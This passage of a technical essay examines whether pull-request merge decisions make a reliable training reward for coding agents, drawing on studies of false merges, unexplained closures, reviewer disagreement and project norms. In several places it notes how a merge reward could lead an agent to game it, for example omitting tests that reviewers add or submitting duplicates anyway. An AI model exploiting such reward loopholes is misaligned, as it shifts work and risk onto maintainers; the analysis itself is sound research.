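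In Zhang's data, when someone other than the submitter made the decision, 93.3% of pull requests without comments were merged, compared with 82.1% of those with comments. Comments could still help pull requests get merged, because reviewers may comment mainly on the ones with problems. Suppose Jonas receives 100 simple fixes, comments on none of them, and merges 95. He also receives 100 changes with fixable flaws. Without comments, he would merge 40 of these, but he comments on all of them, the contributors respond, and he merges 70. His comments added 30 merges, yet the pull requests he commented on have a merge rate of 70%, compared with 95% for the rest.

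This also helps explain why more comments can be associated with either higher or lower chances of merging. Dey and Mockus found that pull requests with more general discussion were merged less often, but those with more comments on the code itself were merged more often. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agent ones. They suggest that a long review of an agent's work may reflect how much needed correcting. A comment can mean that the reviewer is interested or that the code has problems, and counting comments doesn't distinguish the two.

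Pull requests with more commits at submission are less likely to be merged, probably because they contain larger changes. But Zhang and colleagues found that pull requests with more commits by the time of the decision are more likely to be merged. They explain that contributors add commits in response to reviewers' requests, and those who do so are more likely to get their changes in. An agent would not benefit from this effect by splitting its work into extra commits before submitting it.

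How long a pull request stays open is partly a consequence of the merge decision. In the 2014 data, the median was 434 minutes for merged pull requests and 2,250 minutes for unmerged ones. Maintainers can merge an obvious fix at once, but they have little reason to close an unwanted change quickly. A long wait may lower the chance of a merge because the surrounding code changes in the meantime, but it may equally mean that the maintainers lost interest on the first day.

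*Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* (Dey and Mockus, 2020) predicted whether a pull request would be merged within 30 days, using time open, capped at 30 days, as one of the predictors. Any pull request open for longer than that counted as unmerged, so time open was linked to the outcome by definition. Without time open and the two comment counts, none of which is known at submission, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.89.

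A submitter's history is partly a product of earlier merge decisions. *On the impact of pull request decisions* (Legay, Decan and Mens, 2018) found that, in three large projects, people who kept contributing had higher acceptance rates, and that rejections led to fewer contributions later. Some people with long records may have become better programmers, but others have long records simply because maintainers accepted their early work and they stayed. Dey and Mockus left out GitHub's own label for a person's connection to a project because they suspected that GitHub updates it retroactively. If it does, the problem is worse than with submitter history, because a merge could create the connection that seems to predict it.

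Even proof that being on the core team makes a merge more likely would not settle whether a training reward should reflect that effect. Core members may write better changes (a higher q), or reviewers may accept their bad changes more often (a higher α) or reject their good ones less often (a lower β). All three raise the merge rate, but a reward should reflect only the first.

None of these studies can separate the three, because none includes a judgement of the code that is independent of the merge decision. In both papers, Dey and Mockus define the quality of a pull request as its probability of being merged, so by definition no group of pull requests can be worse than its merge rate suggests.

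## Does a merge mean the code is correct?

Researchers have judged code independently of the merge decision by using automated tests, second reviewers, code-checking tools and records of later bug fixes. Each method gives a partial answer, but together the results suggest that a merge is weaker evidence of correct code than it looks.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

The most direct comparison of tests with maintainers' decisions is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written for those tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests.

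METR used the other 31 patches, which had failed the tests, to check whether the tests reject good work. These patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. METR therefore assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

METR uploaded the patches to a private GitHub copy of each project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. It didn't tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason if they didn't accept it, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

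METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

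Maintainers could give three main reasons for a refusal:

- core functionality: the patch did not fix the issue, or had bugs
- breaking other code: the patch damaged something else in the project
- code quality: the code was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's standards

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality problems in its patches that had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models.

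If a maintainer rejects a patch because it doesn't fix the issue, even though it passes the tests, they have caught an error that a test-based reward would miss. If the maintainer objects only to the code's quality, the code may still work.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that Cognition built with the maintainers of 36 projects. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainers' criteria therefore ruled out a merge.

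FrontierCode also covers newer models than METR's study did. A solution scores zero if it has any flaw that the maintainers consider a reason not to merge, and otherwise its score depends on a longer list of criteria. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The tasks are meant to be difficult, so these scores aren't directly comparable to METR's.

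METR does not claim that agents cannot satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work during review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. It also notes that it used one benchmark and one agent set-up, and that models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better.

### A second look at 47 merged patches

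For merge labels, the most useful number in METR's study is 68%, the share of previously merged human patches that current maintainers approved when they reviewed the same code. They rejected 15 of the 47. The sample is small, with a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 47), or about 0.068, and a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with 81%, so a gap remains across the whole interval.

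The review conditions could have raised or lowered the 32% figure, so it doesn't show how often merges are wrong, or even how often maintainers disagree with them. The maintainers had no CI and had to rely on METR's statement that the patches had passed tests. The issues were old, and a project's standards can change after a merge. The maintainers were also reviewing an earlier version of the code than the one they work on now. All of this could have made them more hesitant than usual to accept a patch. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, and they may have recognised some human patches because the code was already in their projects. Both would make acceptance more likely.

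A refusal in this study was also milder than a closure, because it meant only that the maintainer wanted changes. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. Many of the refusals were probably like Jonas's request for a warning message and a test, which only delayed Mira's fix.

Even a perfectly realistic second review wouldn't reveal the error rates. Suppose two maintainers judge the same changes independently, with the same α and β. The probability that the second accepts a change that the first has merged is:

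P(second accepts | first merged) = [(1 − β)²q + α²(1 − q)] / [(1 − β)q + α(1 − q)]

Suppose maintainers never merge bad changes (α = 0) but reject 32% of good ones (β = 0.32). A second maintainer would then merge 68% of the changes the first one merged, whatever share of submissions is good (q), and every merged change would be good. The repeat rate is also about 68% if maintainers merge every good change (β = 0) and 15% of bad ones (α = 0.15), and only 20% of submissions are good. In that case, 37.5% of merged changes are bad. The second maintainer's refusals are all mistakes in the first case and all correct in the second. A 68% repeat rate is therefore a sign that merge decisions are unreliable, but it can't show whether the errors are false merges or false closures.

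### Disagreement in everyday review

Reviewers also disagree in normal conditions. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) studied four projects from OpenStack (cloud-computing software) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications). Reviewers there score each patch +2 (approve), +1 (support), −1 (object) or −2 (block). Of the 49,694 patches with more than one reviewer, about 27% received both a positive and a negative score for the same version of the code. The share ranged from 15% to 37% across the four projects.

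Not all of these reviewers disagreed about whether the patch belonged in the project. A −1 can be a request for another revision, and only 7% to 9% of the patches with opposing scores received a −2. But reviewers can stay out of a discussion once somebody else has objected, so some disagreement never appears in the scores.

In one Qt review, the first reviewer gave a patch +2, and a second then gave it −2 because they thought its scope was too narrow. The two reviewers argued for five days without agreeing. A month later, the contributor abandoned the patch and never submitted another to that project. In training data, the patch would get a reward of 0, although one of the two qualified reviewers was ready to merge it as it stood.

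The order of the scores was also related to the outcome. When a +2 came before a −2, the four projects merged 43% to 58% of the patches. When the −2 came first, they merged 75% to 94%, although there were only 91 such patches. The late supporter may have gotten the patch merged despite the objection, or the discussion may already have resolved it.

Reviewers can disagree about what counts as a bug. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts classified 60 code review comments as identifying a bug, making a valid suggestion or being noise. Each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

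### Bugs that get past reviewers

Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) identified 187 bugs that reviewers had missed in 173 pull requests, using data from 77 GitHub projects. About half were semantic bugs, in which the code runs but doesn't do what its author intended. A count like this can't show how often merged code is incorrect, because nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered.

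*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which developers reviewed a realistic change containing a security flaw planted by the researchers. As *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises the result, developers often missed the flaw, though it was well known and easy to detect. Many of those who had missed it found it once they were told that the change contained a security flaw, so they evidently had the knowledge but weren't looking for the problem. A maintainer's approval is therefore weak evidence about any kind of defect the maintainer didn't have in mind.

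Reviewers miss defects more often in some changes than in others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with reviews that had missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories. The odds of catching one were about 4.6 times as high when the change was a bug fix. Reviewers who had reviewed the same file before were also more likely to catch a defect, but general reviewing experience didn't help.

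The errors that let insecure code through are therefore partly systematic. Other things being equal, an agent rewarded for merges would lose less reward for a security flaw in a sprawling change than for the same flaw in a bug fix.

These studies all cover reviewed changes, but *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that someone other than the author had approved only 35% of agent pull requests, compared with 53% of human pull requests in the same repositories.

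### Does measured code quality affect acceptance?

Maintainers say they care most about quality. Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* using PMD, which checks Java code against a list of rules without running it. They applied its standard rules to 36,344 pull requests from 28 Java projects, which had accepted 53% of them. PMD found 4.7 million violations of 253 rules.

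They then trained eight kinds of model to predict acceptance from the number of violations of each rule. The average AUC was between 49.8% and 51.3%, no better than guessing. Separating serious violations from trivial ones didn't improve the predictions. Lenarduzzi and colleagues concluded that code quality does not affect acceptance at all.

The paper's counts suggest that violations and acceptance are related. Projects accepted 48% of the pull requests with at least one violation and 61% of those with none. The paper reports a chi-squared result of 0.12 and treats it as proof that the two are unrelated. But 0.12 matches the phi coefficient for these counts, a measure of correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. In a sample this large, a correlation of 0.12 is weak but almost certainly not due to chance.

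The 12-point difference isn't necessarily caused by quality either. A large change has more lines that could break a rule, and maintainers may reject it for its size. Acceptance rates also ranged from 8% to 92% across projects. If projects with low acceptance rates also tend to have more violations, the difference could appear even if violations don't affect acceptance within any project. That would also explain why the models did so badly, since Lenarduzzi and colleagues trained them separately for each project.

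Some of the acceptance labels are probably wrong as well. The recorded acceptance rate was 8% for Spring Boot and about 16% each for Spring Framework, Netty and Hibernate. These are large, successful projects. Their maintainers probably added many contributions by hand and then closed the pull requests, rather than rejecting five out of six. The four projects supplied 32% of the sample, so such errors could hide a real effect of code quality on acceptance.

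PMD's standard rules are also a poor measure of what maintainers mean by quality. The most common violations included missing comments and variables that could have been declared constant, and many projects don't require either comments or constant declarations. The study is good evidence that maintainers don't enforce a generic set of rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they notice bugs or bad design.

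*Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (2021) reached a different result by measuring how statistically predictable the code in OpenStack patches was, based on code that developers actually write. Accepted patches followed common coding patterns more closely than abandoned ones, especially in JavaScript. This fits the survey in which maintainers named breaches of convention as a frequent reason for rejection. A merge reward may therefore teach a coding agent a project's habits more readily than the general qualities that a code checker tests for.

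### Who did the work?

A merge label describes the final version of a pull request, which may include work by people as well as the agent. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. Reviewers had visibly helped with 56 of them (15.4%). In half of these, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits before the merge. Another 20 pull requests had too little history to tell whether reviewers had helped.

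| Agent | Merged pull requests inspected | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits | Share with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 59% |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 23% |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure depends heavily on Codex, as averages over AIDev usually do. Excluding Codex, 28% of the merged pull requests involved visible help. The differences between agents probably have as much to do with how people use them as with the code they write. Codex submits through the developer's own account, so a developer can correct its work before opening the pull request, and the record will then show no help from a reviewer.

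The help was mostly with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions, and less often with the core of the change, so these merges don't usually mean that a human fixed broken code. But if a reviewer writes the missing tests and the agent gets the full reward, training reinforces leaving tests out. Feedback is less of a problem if the developer rewards the whole exchange and not just the agent's first version, because the agent made the revisions itself.

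Human commits of any kind are more common than visible help from reviewers. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) classified the commits in 3,940 merged pull requests by the four agents other than Codex, which doesn't sign its commits. They could attribute every commit to an agent in only 54.1% of the pull requests. They counted unsigned commits as human, so the share with only agent commits is probably higher. Still, up to 46% of these merges may contain code from a person, perhaps often the developer who launched the agent.

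The code survival label that Wang and colleagues tried counts only the agent's own lines. This deals with part of this problem, but the label would not penalise an agent for tests it never wrote.

### Fixes that follow a merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues mainly studied how often merged code needs repair. They started with 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from popular projects in AIDev. For each, they looked for a later pull request that fixed a bug, changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days. Two annotators and an AI model then judged whether the later pull request repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A human checked a sample of the fixes the model had identified and found that 90% were genuine.

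Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges needed such a fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference suggests that maintainers merged somewhat more faulty code from agents, though the agents may also have worked on different tasks. The data end in July 2025, so the ratio may differ for current agents.

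At the time of the merge, agent pull requests that later needed a fix looked much like those that didn't. They had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly fewer review comments, but the number of commits and the amount of rewriting were almost the same. Within the same repository, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another of similar size had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

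The 3.68% is closer to a minimum for the share of merged agent changes with a fault, because the method misses bugs that nobody has noticed, repairs that took more than 30 days, and fixes made in other files or as part of a larger change. It also isn't an estimate of the false merge rate α. To calculate α, researchers would also need to know how many bad changes the maintainers had turned away.

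## Why are pull requests closed without merging?

A merge label assigns 0 to every pull request closed without merging, as if the maintainers had examined the change and found it bad. Several groups of researchers have read closed pull requests one by one and found a visible fault in the code in fewer than half of them, although many were closed without explanation.

### What 350 closures had in common

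For their 2014 study, Gousios and colleagues read 350 randomly chosen pull requests that their software had marked as unmerged, and gave each one a main reason:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The project had in fact merged the change | 19% |
| A newer pull request solved the problem better | 18% |
| No identifiable reason | 15% |
| The implementation was incorrect, missing or not up to project standards | 13% |
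| The submission broke the project's rules for pull requests | 9% |
| The maintainers postponed the change | 8% |
| The change solved no existing problem and added nothing the project needed | 6% |
| Somebody was already building the feature elsewhere | 5% |
| The project had moved on | 4% |
| The project already had the functionality | 2% |
| Tests failed | 1% |

The 13% of closed pull requests attributed to faulty implementations includes changes that worked but ignored the project's standards. Excluding changes that the project had merged and closures without an identifiable reason leaves 66 percentage points, of which faulty implementations and failed tests make up 14, or about 21%. Other work on the same code that superseded the change or made it unnecessary accounts for nearly twice as much.

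### Merges that look like closures

The most common entry in the table is an error in the data. Git, the software that stores a project's history, gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents and its place in that history. Suppose Jonas squashes Mira's two commits into one and adds it to the main branch from his own computer. The new commit has a new identifier, so a search for Mira's original commits finds nothing. Copying selected commits by hand or applying the change as text has the same effect.

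Gousios and colleagues knew about this problem and counted a pull request as merged if it met any of four conditions:

- one of its commits was in the main branch
- a commit in the main branch named the pull request as one that it closed
- one of the last three comments contained the identifier of a commit in the main branch, along with a word such as "merged" or "applied"
- the last comment before the closure contained such a word

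The second condition detects many squashed commits. But if Jonas squashes the commits, doesn't mention the pull request in his commit message and closes it with "Thanks, Mira!", all four conditions fail. The software calculated a merge rate of 84.7%. If 19% of the remaining 15.3% were also merged, the true rate was about 88%.

Other studies have also missed accepted contributions. In *Almost There*, Steinmacher, Pinto and colleagues (2018) looked for people who had never had a contribution accepted by one of 21 popular projects. They excluded anyone with commits in the project's history and surveyed the rest. Of the 335 who replied, 44 said the researchers had misidentified them. Some explained that projects such as Django and AngularJS add contributions by rebasing, which replays commits on top of the latest code and gives them new identifiers. *On the Relationship Between the Developer's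 Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (2021) made no correction and counted cherry-picked commits as unmerged in a set of 2.5 million decided pull requests.

The label stays correct when maintainers squash commits with GitHub's merge function, because GitHub records the squashed commit as the merge (*Testing with Coding Agents*, 2026). Anyone who searches for the original commits instead of using that record will miss more merges than before. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) found that the share of large public projects with at least one such squashed merge rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025.

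### How many closed agent changes had a visible fault?

The closest modern equivalent of the 2014 table comes from Peralta and colleagues, who read 353 closed agent pull requests as well as the merged ones described earlier. They found clear evidence that the agent had failed in 126 (35.7%), such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons, including duplication, inactivity and submission to the wrong place. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for closure.

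The share of closures that are correct negative labels is therefore between about 36%, if none of the unexplained closures involved a bad change, and about 69%, if all of them did.

Even this range is probably too narrow. Before sampling, Peralta and colleagues removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed, which excluded 654 of 4,274 closures. Counting those as unexplained too widens the range to 30–74%.

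The same figures give a rough estimate of the false closure rate β. The filtered set held 6,179 merges and 3,620 closures. If every merge was correct and every workflow closure rejected a good change, β is about 15% if the unexplained closures were all correct and 27% if they were all wrong. These assumptions are crude, since false merges would raise β and pull requests opened only as tests would lower it. But the estimates show that maintainers can merge most good changes even when most of their closures are wrong. In the second case, they merge 73% of the good changes, and 64% of the changes they close are good.

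A closure also means different things for different agents. Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure in 48% of the closed Codex pull requests, but only 24% of Devin's. Training that gives every closure a reward of 0 would penalize Devin's code for many closures that had little to do with the code.

Ehsani and colleagues used finer categories. They sampled 600 closed agent pull requests, 562 of which were still accessible. The shares below use those 562 as the denominator, so they are slightly higher than the published shares, which use all 600.

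| Reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human interaction | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 142 | 25% |
| CI or test failure | 99 | 18% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 | 3% |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 | 3% |
| Only setup, configuration or trial changes | 13 | 2% |
| Agent did not follow reviewers' instructions | 9 | 2% |
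| Description misunderstood the task | 7 | 1% |
| Licensing problem | 4 | 1% |
| Wrong branch | 2 | <1% |

By this count, only 24% of closures involved a fault in the code, mostly CI or test failures. Reviewers called the code wrong or incomplete in 34 cases.

The two studies differ partly because Ehsani and colleagues kept the pull requests that no human had engaged with, which became their largest category, while Peralta's team left them out. The two studies may also have treated silent closures differently. If a pull request failed its tests and then closed without a comment, Peralta's team could call it an agent failure based on the test results. In Ehsani's study, it would fit the first category as well as the one for CI failures. The samples also contained different mixes of agents, with Devin supplying 43% of Peralta's.

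The studies' results are more similar when only closures with a known reason are counted. Agent failures then account for 53% of closures in Peralta's sample, while code faults and agent-specific problems (ignored instructions and licensing) together account for 44% in Ehsani's.

### Do the unexplained closures hide bad code?

Two studies of bug fixes suggest that researchers can explain many silent closures if they look further. For each study, researchers read a random sample of just over 300 closed agent fixes from the curated AIDev subset.

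Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found no clear reason for 49% of the closures. They chose to study bug fixes because they expected technical reasons for rejection to be more common there, but they classed only 5.6% of the closures as incorrect fixes and 6.9% as CI failures.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, classed only 4% of unmerged pull requests as closed without a rationale and another 4.6% as never reviewed. Unlike Abujadallah's team, they included Codex, but that can't explain the gap between the two studies, because none of their closures without a rationale came from Codex. A likelier explanation is that they checked linked issues to see whether another merged pull request had solved the problem. They found this in 22% of cases,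 whereas Abujadallah's team classed only 6% as superseded.

Alam and colleagues left few closures unexplained and attributed 39% of all closures to technical faults: failed tests, incorrect or incomplete fixes, and build or deployment failures. That is close to the bottom of the range from 36% to 69%, which suggests that bad code doesn't cause most unexplained closures. However, this is one study of one kind of task, and people who read the pull requests and agree on a reason may still be wrong about why the maintainer closed them.

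A failed test doesn't prove that the code was bad. Abujadallah and colleagues included cases where a problem with the project's infrastructure kept the agent's fix from being merged.

Pull requests are often closed without explanation, whether an agent or a human wrote them. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 109 closed pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from humans. They found no explanation for 69% of the agent closures and 62% of the human ones. In some cases, the contributor had opened and closed the pull request on the same day without any discussion, so a maintainer may never have judged it.

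*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work, up to July 2026. The maintainers gave no reason for 439 of them. Just two projects accounted for 339 of those, so a maintainer's habits can determine how many pull requests in a dataset come with a reason.

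### Work that contributors abandon

Some pull requests close because nobody finishes them. *On Wasted Contributions* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2021) found that 4,450 of 265,325 pull requests (1.7%) from outside contributors to ten large projects were abandoned. The count is based on a search for comments containing words such as "stale" or "no response", so it misses contributors who left without anyone remarking on it.

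The most common reasons for abandoning pull requests included trouble with reviewers' requests, CI failures and merge conflicts, so many of these changes were not ready to merge. Describing abandoned pull requests as valid contributions is therefore too generous as a general rule. But another common reason was that no maintainer had reviewed the work.

*Are You Still Working on This?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) examined 321 abandoned pull requests and surveyed 710 developers. Contributors' lack of time and maintainers' slow responses were important reasons for abandonment. About two-thirds of the maintainers said they simply closed abandoned work, although most contributors said they would be willing to finish somebody else's. Some of these changes might therefore have needed only a different person to finish them.

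A pull request can be closed because the developer who launched the agent lost interest in the work. If the agent could have answered a reviewer and didn't, a reward of 0 is reasonable. If it needed the developer to pass on the reviewer's request, a 0 penalizes the agent for the developer's inaction.

### Closures by a timer

Stale bot, which GitHub released in 2017, is a widely used bot for closing inactive work. It labels a pull request after a set period without activity, posts a warning, and closes it if there is still no activity. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) examined the bot's first year in 20 large projects. In six of them, the bot acted on more than half of the open pull requests in an average month.

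The bot acted more often on complex changes, on work by newcomers and on pull requests with long reviews. Some of these changes were probably worse than average, but the bot doesn't examine the code. If it closes good complex changes more often than good simple ones, β rises with complexity and the label is biased, as in the invented example of small and large changes.

Maintainers sometimes close old pull requests by hand. In June 2016, the maintainers of DefinitelyTyped, a large collection of type definitions for JavaScript code, declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request submitted before May. Labeling these pull requests 0 because they weren't merged would reflect their submission date rather than a judgment of their code.

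Devin can also close its own pull requests after seven days without activity. Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32% of Devin's closures to inactivity, compared with under 4% for each of the other agents. In Alam and colleagues' sample, 27 of the 50 closed Devin fixes were closed for inactivity. A developer who used these labels for training would be basing part of the reward on Devin's auto-close setting.

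### Reasons found only among agents

Nakashima and colleagues report seven reasons for closure that appeared among agent pull requests but not among human ones, including excessive size, needless complexity and distrust of AI-written code. Most of these are weak evidence of a difference between agent and human pull requests, because the sample had only 109 human closures. Size was the reason for 1.5% of the agent closures. If it were equally common among human closures, a sample of 109 would still include no closures for size about 20% of the time. Another of the seven reasons, postponement, accounted for 8% of the closures in the 2014 table, which predates coding agents.

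Other causes are specific to agents. Abujadallah and colleagues attributed 23 of the 306 closures they studied to agents that crashed, became unreachable or produced nothing usable, and three more to limits on how many requests a user could make. Nakashima and colleagues found that some changes failed because the agent couldn't access private data or another repository.

Some developers open pull requests that they never intend to merge. One wrote that a pull request was just an experiment to see how Copilot would handle the task. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which examined 92 closed Claude Code pull requests, 5.4% existed only to trigger automated checks, slightly more than the 4.4% that closed because of technical shortcomings. A label of 0 for such a pull request doesn't measure the quality of the code, which may have done exactly what the developer wanted.

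### Is a duplicate the agent's fault?

Many of these closures are arguably fair. A useful agent should find out what a project needs before writing any code, and a contributor who repeats existing work or builds something nobody wants has failed to do this. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, one maintainer said that unsuccessful contributors hadn't looked for existing patches.

An unwanted change is not a good change, so a label of 0 is correct however well the code works. The agent may not be to blame, since a developer may have told it to build the feature, but the label is still accurate about the change.

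Whether a contributor could have avoided submitting a duplicate depends on which change came first. In the 2014 table, the project already had the functionality in 2% of cases, and somebody was already building it in another 5%. A careful contributor could have discovered most of these. But in 18% of cases, a newer pull request solved the problem better, and the contributor could not have found it beforehand. Alam and colleagues don't separate the two situations, because their 22% covers other fixes that maintainers merged earlier or in parallel.

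Agents often work in parallel, which makes an early check for competing fixes less useful because one can easily appear afterward. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79% of the agent pull requests in the curated AIDev subset were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository, though most of these probably addressed separate tasks.

The newest data support the argument better. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, maintainers flagged 76 pull requests as copies of changes in another open pull request and 18 as fixes for problems already solved. In 15 more, the submitter had taken on an issue that belonged to someone else or was still under discussion. Maintainers closed only 12 in favor of another pull request that took over some of their changes. An agent could have avoided most of these closures by reading the project's open issues and pull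 requests. However, the sample contains only pull requests that annoyed a maintainer enough to be flagged, so careless ones are bound to be common in it.

In 12 cases, maintainers moved useful parts of a superseded pull request into a new one. Similarly, a larger pull request absorbed the agent pull request mentioned earlier. The agent would get a label of 0 for code that the project went on to use.

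Even when a duplicate is the contributor's fault, a label of 0 is an unreliable training signal. One of Steinmacher's respondents had submitted a fix that sat unmerged until somebody else submitted an identical one, which the maintainers accepted. The same code was then labeled 0 in one pull request and 1 in the other. A scoring model given only the task and the code has the same input in both cases, so it can at best give both an intermediate score.

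A merge reward also gives an agent no credit for deciding not to open a pull request. An agent that finds a colleague's fix already waiting for review should stop, but then it can't earn a merge. If it submits its own version anyway, the worst it can get is a 0, and the maintainers will occasionally prefer its version.

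## How much does the decision depend on the project?

Many pull requests are closed without merging more because of a project's scope and rules than because of faulty code. Some rules are conventions, which govern the code itself (its style, the internal functions it calls and how it fits the architecture), and others are process rules, which govern the steps around it (choosing the right branch, adding tests or signing a statement). The changelog entry and the signed statement, described as conventions in Mira's story, are process rules because an agent can comply with them without writing its code differently.

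*On the Use of Agentic Coding* describes two closed Claude Code pull requests that illustrate how scope and conventions affect merge decisions. In one project, reviewers cited a policy document and rejected a large-scale change because it offered too little benefit. In another, maintainers closed a pull request that bypassed the project's serialization code, which converts data into a form that programs can store or send.

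In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a process rule. They asked a Qwen model to extend a function in Jinja, a library that fills in text templates. The model's code passed all 171 functional checks, and the model also added tests and updated the documentation. But it didn't add a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires and the task description didn't mention.

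Some of a project's rules appear only in its code. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models, repairs certain malformed characters when its main encoder can't accept them, and a comment explains why. When He and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to add a new way of splitting text, the model's code called the same encoder without the repair. The code passed all 18 functional checks, but ignoring the local convention also produced a bug, because the code would fail on text with those characters.

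### How far apart are projects?

Russo estimated how much the outcomes of pull requests differ between repositories. He used a multilevel model, which estimates how far each repository's typical outcome lies from the overall average and how much pull requests vary around it. The variance between repositories is τ², and the variance within them is σ². The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total that lies between repositories:

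ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Russo illustrates this with waiting times. Suppose maintainers resolve three pull requests in repository A after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and three in repository B after 20, 40 and 80 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the waits are equally spread out within each repository, but the typical waits differ by a factor of twenty, so roughly nine-tenths of the variance lies between the repositories. If the waits within each repository spanned a factor of fifty, with the same typical values, that share would drop to a little under half. The ICC can therefore change even when the repositories are as far apart as before.

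Because a pull request is either rejected or not, the model assigns each one a hidden tendency to be rejected, measured on a continuous scale. The ICC describes variation on this scale, where σ² is fixed at about 3.29. Russo compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones in the same 280 repositories, adjusting for the size of the change and for repository features such as popularity and language. The ICC for rejection was 0.27 for agent pull requests and 0.13 for human ones. The variance between repositories was 2.39 times as large for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% interval 1.71 to 3.47).

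If a typical repository rejects 25% of both agent and human pull requests, one that is stricter by one standard deviation would reject about 50% of agent pull requests and 40% of human ones. One that is more lenient by one standard deviation would reject about 10% and 14%, respectively. The repository therefore matters a lot, especially for agents, but 73% of the latent variance for agents is between pull requests in the same repository.

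The study is observational, so it can't show that maintainers' standards cause these differences. Repositories may reject different shares of pull requests because the changes they receive differ in quality (q), because their maintainers make errors at different rates (α or β), or both. Repositories also differ in which agents submit to them. In a related sample, 285 of 392 repositories had received pull requests from only one of the five agents, and the comparison between agents and humans didn't adjust for which agent submitted the pull request.

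Some of the difference probably exists before any maintainer sees the code. Agent pull requests also varied more in size between repositories than human ones did, and the author sets a pull request's initial size before review begins. The role of the developer who launched the agent accounted for about 10% of the variance in rejection between repositories. Russo couldn't test the effect of written policies on agent contributions, because only 7 of 316 repositories had one in force.

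### Do maintainers reject unfamiliar code?

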